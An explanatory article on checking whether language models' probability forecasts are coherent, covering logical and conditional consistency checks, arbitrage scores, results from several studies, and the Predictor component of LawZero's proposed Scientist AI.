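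Questions about politics or technology are harder to treat this way, because someone has to decide which combinations of outcomes are possible. If the tester leaves out a possible combination, the set of coherent forecasts becomes too small, and a coherent forecaster may appear to fail. Real violations may go unnoticed if the tester includes an impossible one. Small checks carry the same risk, but a person or another model can inspect the wording of two or three questions far more easily than the joint possibilities of forty. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to reject groups of questions that did not have the intended relation, for example when the detailed rules for deciding one question did not negate the rules for the other.

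## Checks on negation, implication, conjunction and disjunction

The simplest checks on small groups of questions involve no conditional probabilities. In the table, P(A) is the forecaster's probability for event A.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.35 and 0.88 (total 1.23) |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A′), where A′ is A in other words | 0.03 and 0.10 |
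| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B | 0.90 for A, 0.80 for B |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 0.8 and 0.7, but 0.4 for both (minimum 0.5) |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.6 for at least one (maximum 0.5) |
| Sum rule | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.5 and 0.4; 0.3 for both, 0.7 for at least one (0.9 against 1.0) |
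| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.6 for at least one; 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B but not A |
| Partition | P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ) = 1, where exactly one of the events must happen | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 (total 1.2) |

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the failing answers for negation, paraphrase and implication, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when asked each question in a separate chat. The model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10% chance of a death toll in "four figures". It also gave Nvidia's shares a 90% chance of closing below $140 on some day in 2026, but only an 80% chance of closing below $150. The other rows use made-up numbers.

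If A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.7, the probability of "A and B" must be between 0.5 and 0.7. A has a 0.2 probability of not happening, and B has 0.3. Even if these failures never coincide, the probability that at least one occurs is only 0.5, so both events must happen with a probability of at least 0.5. The upper limit is 0.7 because B happens whenever both do.

The sum rule, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), holds because both sides count an outcome once if only one of the events happens and twice if both do. It is stricter than the limits on "and" and "or", since the failing answers in its row satisfy both sets of limits.

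In general an equation is harder to satisfy than an inequality. If A implies B and the right answers are 10% and 60%, a forecaster can say 50% and 55% and still pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes every check in the table except "but" and partitions of three or more events. (The "but" check is really a partition as well, since A, B without A, and neither event are three outcomes of which exactly one must occur.)

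### From one question to a group of related ones

Paleka and colleagues built a pipeline that produces these groups automatically. It starts with base questions, each with a title, a body that defines what counts as "yes", and a resolution date. They collected more than 500 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 242 of these passed a check for clarity. They also used 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. News articles mostly report things that happened, so a model also changed names and details in the questions to keep nearly every answer from being "yes".

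Negation and paraphrase checks need one base question, while "and" and "or" checks need two. To avoid unrelated pairings, such as SpaceX's valuation with Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a language model rates 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the pipeline keeps the 200 highest-rated for each check. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes the title and body of each variant. For example, it combines a question about a US law on the ethical use of AI in energy management with one about a national AI policy in Canada, and asks whether both will happen before 2028. A fixed rule sets the combined question's resolution date, usually to the later of the two original dates.

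GPT-4o first rejects groups of questions that lack the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answers each remaining question separately, seeing only its title and body. The pipeline computes the arbitrage score of each group's answers and counts the group as a violation if the score is at least 0.01.

Paleka and colleagues had a language model write each compound event as a question with its own rules. Showing the forecaster the two original questions and adding "both of these" would have been easier, but they thought an unnatural format might make a model behave differently from how it behaves on ordinary questions. They found that only the newest models of the time could write correct rules for a compound event.

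None of these steps requires a known outcome, so the researchers also generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them as a prototype for testing long-range forecasts. Anyone can run these checks on a new model today, before the questions resolve and Brier scores can be computed.

### When the question is at fault

If a supposed negation does not exactly negate the original, a coherent forecaster will fail the check. Deadlines are easy to get wrong. One Metaculus question that Paleka and colleagues collected is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its body counts any landing up to 31 December 2030.

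Suppose a writer negates only the title and asks whether no landing will have happened by the start of 2030. A landing during 2030 would then make the answer to both questions "yes". A forecaster that sees a 3% chance of a landing by the end of 2029 and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 should answer 10% to the original question and 97% to the supposed negation. These answers add up to 107% and have an arbitrage score of 0.022, more than twice the threshold, even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts.

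Loose wording can also make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Filbry and colleagues asked whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and treated his still holding the job on 1 January 2027 as the negation. If he resigned, both answers would be "no", so a coherent forecaster's probabilities should add up to less than 100%. Another pair asks whether Bitcoin will trade above $120,000 "before August 1" and whether it will stay at or below that price "through August 1". If it first rose above that price on August 1, both answers would again be "no". These gaps matter especially in their study because they count any deviation, however small, as a violation.

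The paraphrases include whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether courts will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so an older model, Qwen 2.5, may be coherent in giving 70% to the first question and 60% to the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30% and 35% are harder to reconcile, since a court that strikes down a rule normally blocks it too.

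A human audit can put a limit on how common such mistakes are. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write negations, partitions and chains of nested events. A language model then checked them for mistakes and rejected one of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains and 35 of 404 partitions, so partitions seem to be the hardest to write. The researchers read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no mistakes. With 95% confidence, fewer than 5.8% of the approved groups of each kind are faulty.

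### Violation rates in 2024

The strongest evidence of incoherence in Paleka and colleagues' study came from o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table gives the share of groups on which o1-mini's arbitrage score was at least 0.01.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
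| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| Sum rule | 65% | 57% |
| But | 60% | 63% |

Many of these failures were large. The average score on negations was 0.07 to 0.08, and a forecaster that gives 63% to both an event and its negation scores 0.07. The violation rates for implication and "and" are probably low partly because an inequality allows a range of probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because "or" is also an inequality and o1-mini violated it about half the time.

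OpenAI has replaced o1-mini several times since, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Fourteen questions about one number

Andrews and Sarkar tested much newer models and avoided faulty wording by using 14 events built from the same four ranges of a stock's return on the next trading day. The events include negations, implications, unions and partitions, and the linear program checks them all together.

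The sample consisted of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from August to December 2025. For each stock-day, each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and answered each of the 14 questions in a fresh session. The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The average arbitrage score ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral Small's score means that, on average, at least one of its answers was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more. On a single negation, the same score would mean that the two answers added up to about 140% or 60%. GPT-OSS-120B's minimum error averaged a fifth of a percentage point and reached one percentage point on only six of the 100 stock-days. Differences were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models.

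Scores also depend on how tightly the questions are connected. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed and changed only the relations between them. Each set had questions about four ranges for one stock and four combinations of ranges for two stocks. In some sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock ranges, so the answers had to satisfy one more equation. The average score was about 0.001 higher for these sets. A similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.002, which is about as large as the model's whole score on the original 14 questions. It therefore makes little sense to compare scores from studies that used different sets of questions.

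For returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, the model's average scores were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times its next-day score. The longer horizon may not be the reason, because the scores did not rise between two years and ten, and the wording was also more complicated to exclude stocks that might no longer be listed.

### Answers or beliefs

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the elicitation, again only with GPT-OSS-120B. They chose this model for detailed study partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials, so less coherent models may respond differently.

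Asking about an event and its complement in the same prompt lowered the arbitrage score, while pairing less related events raised it. When the researchers put all 14 questions into one prompt, the score fell almost to zero, about what rounding could produce.

Next they added remarks that had little or nothing to do with the forecast, such as that the requester had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of these remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of the worst was that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

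A remark like that could make the model's answers incoherent if it pulls them all in the same direction. Suppose the model would have given 40% to an event and 60% to its complement, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%.

Relevant information did not reliably help either. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. But a recent headline about the company made them much less coherent, as did instructions to start from the past frequencies and then apply judgment.

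The researchers asked each question five times. The model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging the five runs improved coherence only modestly. Its incoherence therefore came mostly from stable responses to the wording of each question.

Filbry and colleagues also found that asking questions together reduced violations. They used 30 groups of questions about politics, markets and other public events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and check. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the same chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single group for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. They conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack a lasting common representation to keep their answers consistent across separate conversations.

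Coherence within one chat is weak evidence that the model has coherent beliefs. A model that has just given 35% to a blockade of Taiwan can get 65% for no blockade by subtraction. If the questions came in the opposite order and it began with 88% for no blockade, it could say 12% for a blockade. Both conversations would be coherent, but their probabilities for a blockade would differ by 23 percentage points. Similarly, a model that sees all 14 questions about a stock needs to choose only four numbers and can get the rest by addition.

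Asking the questions separately does not give a clear view of the model's beliefs either. A remark about coffee can affect how well the answers fit together, which would not happen if they reflected a fixed set of probabilities inside the model. These tests therefore measure the coherence of answers under a particular elicitation. That is still worth knowing, because someone who asks a chatbot one question in a new conversation relies on this kind of answer.

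A tester should therefore ask the questions separately. Asking them together turns much of the test into an exercise in arithmetic.

### Do current systems still fail?

FutureSearch states that current agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright, referring to agents that spend several minutes on each question and read dozens of web pages. It gives no violation rates, so it is hard to tell how large a discrepancy it would count as an outright failure.

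Yuan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They measured the forecasts of GPT-5.1, a November 2025 model with web search, before training another model to correct them. For negations and partitions, they squared the difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1. The average was 0.047 for negations and 0.224 for partitions, or typical (root-mean-square) errors of 22 and 47 percentage points. On chains of nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%, the average violation between neighbouring questions was 1.9 percentage points.

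Some of the disagreement may be about what to count as a failure. An average squared error of 0.047 could mean that most negation pairs were off by about 22 points. It could also mean that about one pair in 20 was off by nearly 100 points, for instance because the model overlooked the word "not", while the others were fine. In that case it would be fair to say that GPT-5.1 rarely failed. The count also depends on the threshold. GPT-OSS-120B was incoherent by Andrews and Sarkar's standard on many stock-days, but its average score on the stock questions was 0.0021, well below the 0.05 that corresponds to Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a negation.

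The choice of checks and questions could explain more of the difference. FutureSearch gives negation and implication as examples, whereas GPT-5.1's largest errors were on partitions. On negations, GPT-5.1's squared error was nearly five times as high for questions from prediction markets (0.077) as for questions built from datasets such as economic statistics (0.016). On partitions, its squared error was higher for dataset questions (0.328) than for market questions (0.120).

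FutureSearch also used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had them do more research, which could make their answers steadier because separate runs would be more likely to find the same evidence. Random variation between runs has a large effect on GPT-5.1's answers. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of every question, the squared error fell by 76% for negations but by only 21% for partitions.

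These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the error is random. Let *N* be the part of the squared error that comes from independent variation between runs, and *S* the part that stays the same in every run. Averaging ten runs divides *N* by ten and leaves *S* unchanged. For negations this gives

*S* + *N* = 0.0468 and *S* + *N*/10 = 0.0112

so *N* = 0.0396 and *S* = 0.0072. About 85% of the squared error on negations was random. The same calculation for partitions, where averaging reduced the error from 0.2237 to 0.1763, gives only about 24%.

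This also limits how much of the negation error badly written questions could explain, since a faulty question would stay faulty in all ten runs. Most of the partition error, however, remains after averaging, and the audit makes it unlikely that faulty questions are the main cause. It would therefore be premature to treat these checks as solved, at least for partitions, until someone publishes violation rates for the newest agents on a question set that includes partitions.

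### Human errors and sampling noise

People break the same rules. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of Linda, a politically active former philosophy student. Most thought it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is a conjunction error, because the probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the probability of A.

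Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, also found incoherent judgments in language models, although only in simple settings with two events, as Filbry and colleagues point out. Zhu and Griffiths link the models' errors to an account of human judgment in which people estimate a probability from a few samples they recall or imagine.

Sampling noise alone can produce many conjunction errors. Suppose the right probabilities are 35% for A and 30% for "A and B", and a forecaster estimates each from a separate set of ten samples. The forecaster will give "A and B" the higher probability about 32% of the time. But if both estimates use the same number of samples, this can never happen more than half the time, because the estimate for A is higher on average. Sampling noise therefore can't fully explain why most people get the Linda problem wrong,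 and there must also be some systematic effect.

One version of the sampling account adds such an effect, a pull towards 50%, as if the forecaster were allowing for having drawn too few samples. The pull does not change the total for an event and its negation, because one answer rises by as much as the other falls. In a partition of six events, most of the answers rise. If each answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, a total of 100% becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, or 140%. This would fit GPT-5.1's pattern of mostly random errors on negations and mostly systematic ones on partitions, but it is only a possibility, because a squared error does not show whether the totals were above or below 100%.

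The account fits GPT-OSS-120B less well, because random samples should vary between runs and this model nearly always gave the same answer. GPT-5.1 searched the web in each run and may have found different articles, while GPT-OSS-120B had all its evidence in the prompt. Averaging more runs can remove much of the incoherence in GPT-5.1's negations, but it can do little for a model that gives the same incoherent answers every time.

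## Checks on conditional probabilities and hidden causes

Many of the forecasts people need are conditional. A party thinking of bringing down a coalition wants to know how likely an early election is if the government falls, which may differ greatly from how likely one is overall. The laws of probability connect conditional forecasts with unconditional ones, so each law can be used to check whether the forecasts are coherent.

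Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 30% chance of falling before June. The forecaster gives an early election this year an 80% chance if the government falls and a 20% chance if it survives. If the government falls and an early election follows, the forecaster gives the opposition a 50% chance of winning. In 1,000 possible futures that match these probabilities, the government falls in 300. An early election follows in 240 of those, and the opposition wins in 120 of the 240. The government survives in the other 700, and 140 of these have an early election.

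In the table, A is the fall of the government, B an early election, and C an opposition win.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
| Chain of two conditions | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 |
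| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B) | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63 |

P(B given A) is the share of the futures with A that also have B, which is P(A and B)/P(A). Multiplying by P(A) gives the product rule. The chain uses this rule twice, the second time with "A and B" as the condition. Total probability comes from splitting the elections into those that follow a fall and those that don't, and applying the product rule to each part.

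Bayes' rule follows from applying the product rule in either order. P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) both equal P(A and B), and dividing both by P(B) gives the rule. In the example, 240 of the 380 early elections follow a fall, or 63%. A forecaster that confused the two conditional probabilities and answered 80% to both would fail the check, because 0.38 × 0.80 is 0.304 and 0.30 × 0.80 is 0.24, when the two products should be equal.

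By the law of total probability, the overall forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them. A 15% forecast for an early election would be incoherent, however likely the government is to fall, if the forecasts conditional on the government falling and on it surviving were both above 15% or both below it.

The product rule can detect errors that the simpler check on "and" misses. Suppose the forecaster gives only 15% to "the government falls and an early election follows". That is within the 0% to 30% limits for "and", but the product rule requires 24%. A bettor can exploit the difference with a conditional ticket on an election. The ticket pays $1 if the government falls and an election follows, pays nothing if the government falls without one, and refunds the buyer if the government survives.

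The bettor buys a ticket on both events for 15 cents, sells a conditional ticket for 80 cents, and sells four fifths of a ticket on the government's fall for 24 cents. If the government survives, the bettor refunds the conditional ticket and keeps 24 − 15 = 9 cents. If it falls, the bettor owes 80 cents on the fall, which leaves 80 + 24 − 15 − 80 = 9 cents. If there is also an election, the bettor collects a dollar from the ticket on both events and owes a dollar on the conditional ticket, so the profit is still 9 cents.

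In Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic market, the same three answers have an arbitrage score of 0.013, just above the threshold of 0.01. The trader secures this profit by moving the price of the fall from 30% to 25.5%, the conditional price from 80% to 74.9%, and the price of both events happening from 15% to 19.1%.

Some checks are easier than others for an uninformative forecaster to pass. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies total probability but fails the product rule (0.25 against 0.50) and the chain (0.125 against 0.50). One that ignores conditions also satisfies total probability, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. Ignoring the condition may even be right for some questions, such as Paleka and colleagues' example of whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win the House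 of Representatives in 2026.

### How often o1-mini failed

Paleka and colleagues tested the product rule, the chain rule and the law of total probability. They left out a separate check on Bayes' rule because they thought the other checks already covered conditional probabilities. The table gives the share of groups that o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed under each of their two scores.

| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news articles | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news articles |
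|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 41% | 66% | 52% | 70% |
| Chain of two conditions | 30% | 54% | 45% | 71% |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 69% | 63% |

Although the researchers matched the two thresholds, the frequentist score gives more failures in every row here. The exact rates therefore reflect the choice of score as much as the model, which is now obsolete. The average arbitrage scores, between 0.03 and 0.07, were no higher than o1-mini's averages on plain negations.

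### Conditional questions are hard to ask

One can check a conditional forecast for coherence even if its condition never occurs, but the check is much weaker when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a condition a probability of 1%, a consequence 80% if the condition occurs, and both together 0.2%. The first and last figures imply a conditional probability of 20% instead of the stated 80%. But the product rule compares 0.8% with 0.2%, and the arbitrage score is only 0.002, a fifth of the threshold, so the forecasts pass. If the condition has a probability of zero, any conditional forecast passes.

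The words "if B happens" are also ambiguous, since they can mean "if we learn that B has happened" or "if someone makes B happen". In the first sense, a person can expect a bad economy if the Democrats win without thinking that their win would cause it.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example with exact numbers. A laboratory recorded 500 batteries from two production lines, and its technicians chose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast.

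| Production line | Slow charging: kept its capacity | Fast charging: kept its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 22 of 108 | 20 of 113 |
| Newer | 182 of 233 | 31 of 46 |

Of the 341 batteries with slow charging, 204 kept their capacity, or 59.8%. That is the right answer for someone who learns that a battery had slow charging. It overstates the benefit of slow charging, because the technicians mostly used it on batteries from the newer line, which were better anyway. To predict what would happen if they charged every battery slowly, one has to weight each line's success rate by its share of all 500 batteries:

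0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

In causal inference, this is called an interventional probability and written P(kept its capacity given do(slow)). The weighted average is called the back-door adjustment. It works here because the production line is the only thing that affected both the charging and the outcome.

The product rule uses the probability of keeping capacity given that slow charging was observed, so only 59.8% satisfies it. Slow charging has a probability of 0.682, and 0.682 × 0.598 = 0.408, the share of batteries that were charged slowly and kept their capacity. A forecaster that thought the question was about an intervention would answer 52.6%, which gives a product of 0.359. It would fail the check by about five percentage points even though it had correctly answered the question as it understood it.

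Potash reduces this risk by asking the model to suppose that it learns the condition "from a completely reliable check". When he wanted an interventional answer, two of his seven models made the opposite mistake on one question each, giving exactly the rate observed in the table. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35% when the right answer was 60.5%, and GLM 5.3 answered 37.5% when the right answer was 27.5%. Both models got every part of the adjustment right when he asked for the parts separately. Two errors are too few to show how often models confuse the two meanings, and a table of counts is a much clearer prompt than a question about politics.

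Conditional probabilities can also be estimated from a model's internal activity, without asking the model for them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of 12 models as they processed statements of the form "Given x, P". The classifiers give probabilities that such a statement is true, false or neither, where "neither" covers cases in which the condition is false, much as a bookmaker cancels a conditional bet. These probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them coherent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. The result provides little evidence about conditional forecasts, because the statements concerned settled facts, such as which country a city is in, and Dies and colleagues deliberately did not rescale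 their numbers into ordinary conditional probabilities.

### When the condition is never observed

People will eventually know whether the government fell. They may never know whether an anonymous source was reliable, although a forecast can depend heavily on it. Coherence checks still apply to such latent variables. If *z* stands for the possible states of the latent variable, the law of total probability becomes

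P(X) = Σ P(*z*) × P(X given *z*)

In one of Potash's questions, several invented newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful newspapers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives each newspaper's record on past stories, and one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. From all this evidence, one can calculate that the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

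0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A forecaster that gives the same answers about the Gazette but a 45% chance of closure is incoherent, and we can tell without finding out what kind of newspaper the Gazette is.

### The Predictor in Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a proposed design for safer AI that relies on this kind of coherence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. The system would help with research without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements for its central component, the Predictor.

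The Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, Q(*y* given *x*), meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior that results from conditioning a fixed prior on a fixed dataset. The prior covers causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, not on what happens after someone reads an answer. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are too few.

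The dataset distinguishes observations from claims. It records a measurement as a fact about the world, but for a sentence on a website it records only that the website published it, and treats the sentence's truth as a latent variable. Since most text consists of claims, most questions one would want to ask the Predictor are about latent variables. Some of these, such as a person's intentions, can never be observed directly.

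The Predictor can answer in two ways. The direct way is a single pass through a neural network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition, fast but potentially incoherent. The slower way averages over possible explanations:

1. A second model, the Explainer, proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question. If the question involves somebody's claim, the truth of that claim must be among them.
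2. The Predictor gives probabilities for these statements, and the system draws a true or false value for each.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of *y* given those values.
4. The system repeats this with other draws and averages the results.

For the textile plant, the Gazette would be careful in about 26% of the draws, and the Predictor would answer 11.4% in those draws and 37.4% in the rest. The average over 100 draws would typically be within about one percentage point of 30.7%, and the direct answer should also be 30.7%.

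The training objective, J, is a number that training is meant to reduce. Bengio and colleagues require J to be zero for the exact posterior and positive for anything else. The posterior is a single probability distribution, so its probabilities always obey the law of total probability. If the Predictor's direct answer differs from the average over explanations, the Predictor can't match the posterior, and J is above zero. J is also above zero when an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities of its steps will be inconsistent with each other.

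J is a stricter test than a coherence check. A Predictor that ignored the dataset and answered from its prior would be perfectly coherent, with an arbitrage score of zero, yet J would still be positive. But one can calculate an arbitrage score from a few answers, while nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements. Bengio and colleagues list the conditions J must satisfy and leave the full training algorithm to later work, so they don't say how much a given inconsistency would raise J.

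They also argue that a question that never resolves can still have a correct answer of a sort. We may never learn whether a politician secretly intends to resign, but "the posterior probability that she intends to resign is below 20%" is a mathematical claim, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. With enough computation, the Predictor could in principle get it right. However, the answer is correct only relative to one prior, and with any realistic amount of computation the Predictor can only approximate it.

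The Predictor must also use a latent statement in its ordinary meaning. It might use "the Gazette is careful" to track something else, such as whether the Gazette writes in a formal style, and its probabilities could still be coherent. Bengio and colleagues expect that a wrong meaning would fit less well with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence across the dataset, and so would explain the data less efficiently. They treat this as an assumption that the system's builders should test.

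The difference between learning and intervening returns when the Predictor's own forecasts affect events. If a trusted forecaster publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, a reader may infer that the bank's accounts look bad. If somebody forces the published number to 90%, it carries no information about the accounts, although it may still start a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Predictor to treat its published forecasts as interventions, which can change its view of the future but not of the past. Ideally the published number *q* is one that remains correct once people have reacted to it:

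*q* = Q(*y* given *x* and do(publish *q*))

If there are several such numbers, separate, auditable code chooses among them. If there are none, it publishes a number that comes as close as possible.

### Potash's test of ordinary models

In a single-author preprint, Potash tested whether seven current language models already have the coherence that Scientist AI's training aims for. None of the models had received that training, so the results are not direct evidence about a trained Predictor.

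He used four families of questions:

| Family | Evidence in the prompt | Variable to average over |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim, with each source's past record | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log and the typical symptoms of three faults | Which fault is present |
| Causal | Counts of batteries by line, charging speed and capacity | The production line |
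| HoVer | Reports on the parts of a compound claim | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

HoVer is an existing collection of claims that take several facts to verify. Potash had a language model split these claims into parts and replace the names with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory. One resulting claim is true only if an invented publisher has its offices in a certain building, the publisher publishes a certain author, and that author writes about certain subjects. The second part links the other two. Except in the causal family, each kind of question came in two versions, one that stated all the probabilities and one that gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually".

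Each model answered every question in a separate call and never saw its other answers. A latent variable with two states takes five calls: one for P(X), two for the probabilities of the states, and two for P(X) given each state. Potash then compared the direct answer with the weighted average *D* of the others. His residual is the difference in log-odds:

*r* = ln[P(X) / (1 − P(X))] − ln[*D* / (1 − *D*)]

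Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the Gazette is careful, a 10% chance that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful, and a 40% chance that it closes if the Gazette isn't. Then *D* is 0.31. If the model's direct answer is 40%, the residual is −0.41 − (−0.80) = 0.39. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash excluded questions whose true probabilities were below 10% or above 90%, or whose answer hardly depended on the latent variable, because almost any model would look coherent on them.

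A residual can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however one asks. To separate the two, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings. If a question's residuals are 0.4, −0.4 and 0, they average zero and look like noise. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, most of the incoherence persists. With σ² for the average variance across wordings and *r̄* for a question's mean residual, his estimate is

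(persistent residual)² = average of *r̄*² − σ²/3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy residuals leaves a third of the noise variance. The same reasoning was used to separate random error from stable error in GPT-5.1's negations and partitions, but there the variation came from repeated runs with the same wording.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
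|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

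The mean residual ignores signs and covers 90 questions in their first wording. The persistent residual is a root-mean-square over the reworded questions, so a few large conflicts can push it above the mean, as they do for DeepSeek. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model produces as it reasons.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Both were significantly better than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but Potash concludes that GLM's incoherence is mostly noise while Gemini's persists. That may be right, but the intervals for their persistent residuals overlap widely, and the estimates come from only 57 reworded questions.

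No fixed correction would remove the persistent part. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its weighted averages and Gemini's lower, but these tendencies were small compared with the variation from question to question. Nor could one simply replace the direct answer with the average, which was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. (Larger residuals did go with larger errors in every model.)

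The models had little trouble with the arithmetic, and no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on source and diagnostic questions that stated all the probabilities. On verbal diagnostic questions, Gemini and Haiku had mean residuals of 0.075 and 0.110. These rose to 0.64 and 0.80 on verbal HoVer questions, which combine several uncertain parts, so verbal descriptions were not the main difficulty.

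The models also passed a simpler test, in which their probabilities for the states of a latent variable typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. GPT-5.1 had made large errors on partitions of real events, but Potash's models are newer, and his prompts contained all the evidence and listed only two or three states. He also reports medians, which a minority of large errors would not affect.

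Longer reasoning did not predict better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and DeepSeek, which used by far the most, came third. That comparison mixes different companies' models at different effort settings, so Potash also compared wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 and every interval including zero. He didn't vary the effort setting, so telling a model to think for longer might still make it more coherent. Switching reasoning on at all may matter much more, since it greatly improved how models updated their beliefs in Filbry and colleagues' experiments.

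### Separate calls and shared conversations

Potash used only separate calls. His residuals might be much smaller in a shared conversation, but part of the reduction could come from the model calculating its last answer from the earlier ones, as it can with negations. Filbry and colleagues compared the two settings and found that even Qwen 2.5, which has no reasoning mode, became markedly more coherent when it answered related questions in one conversation.

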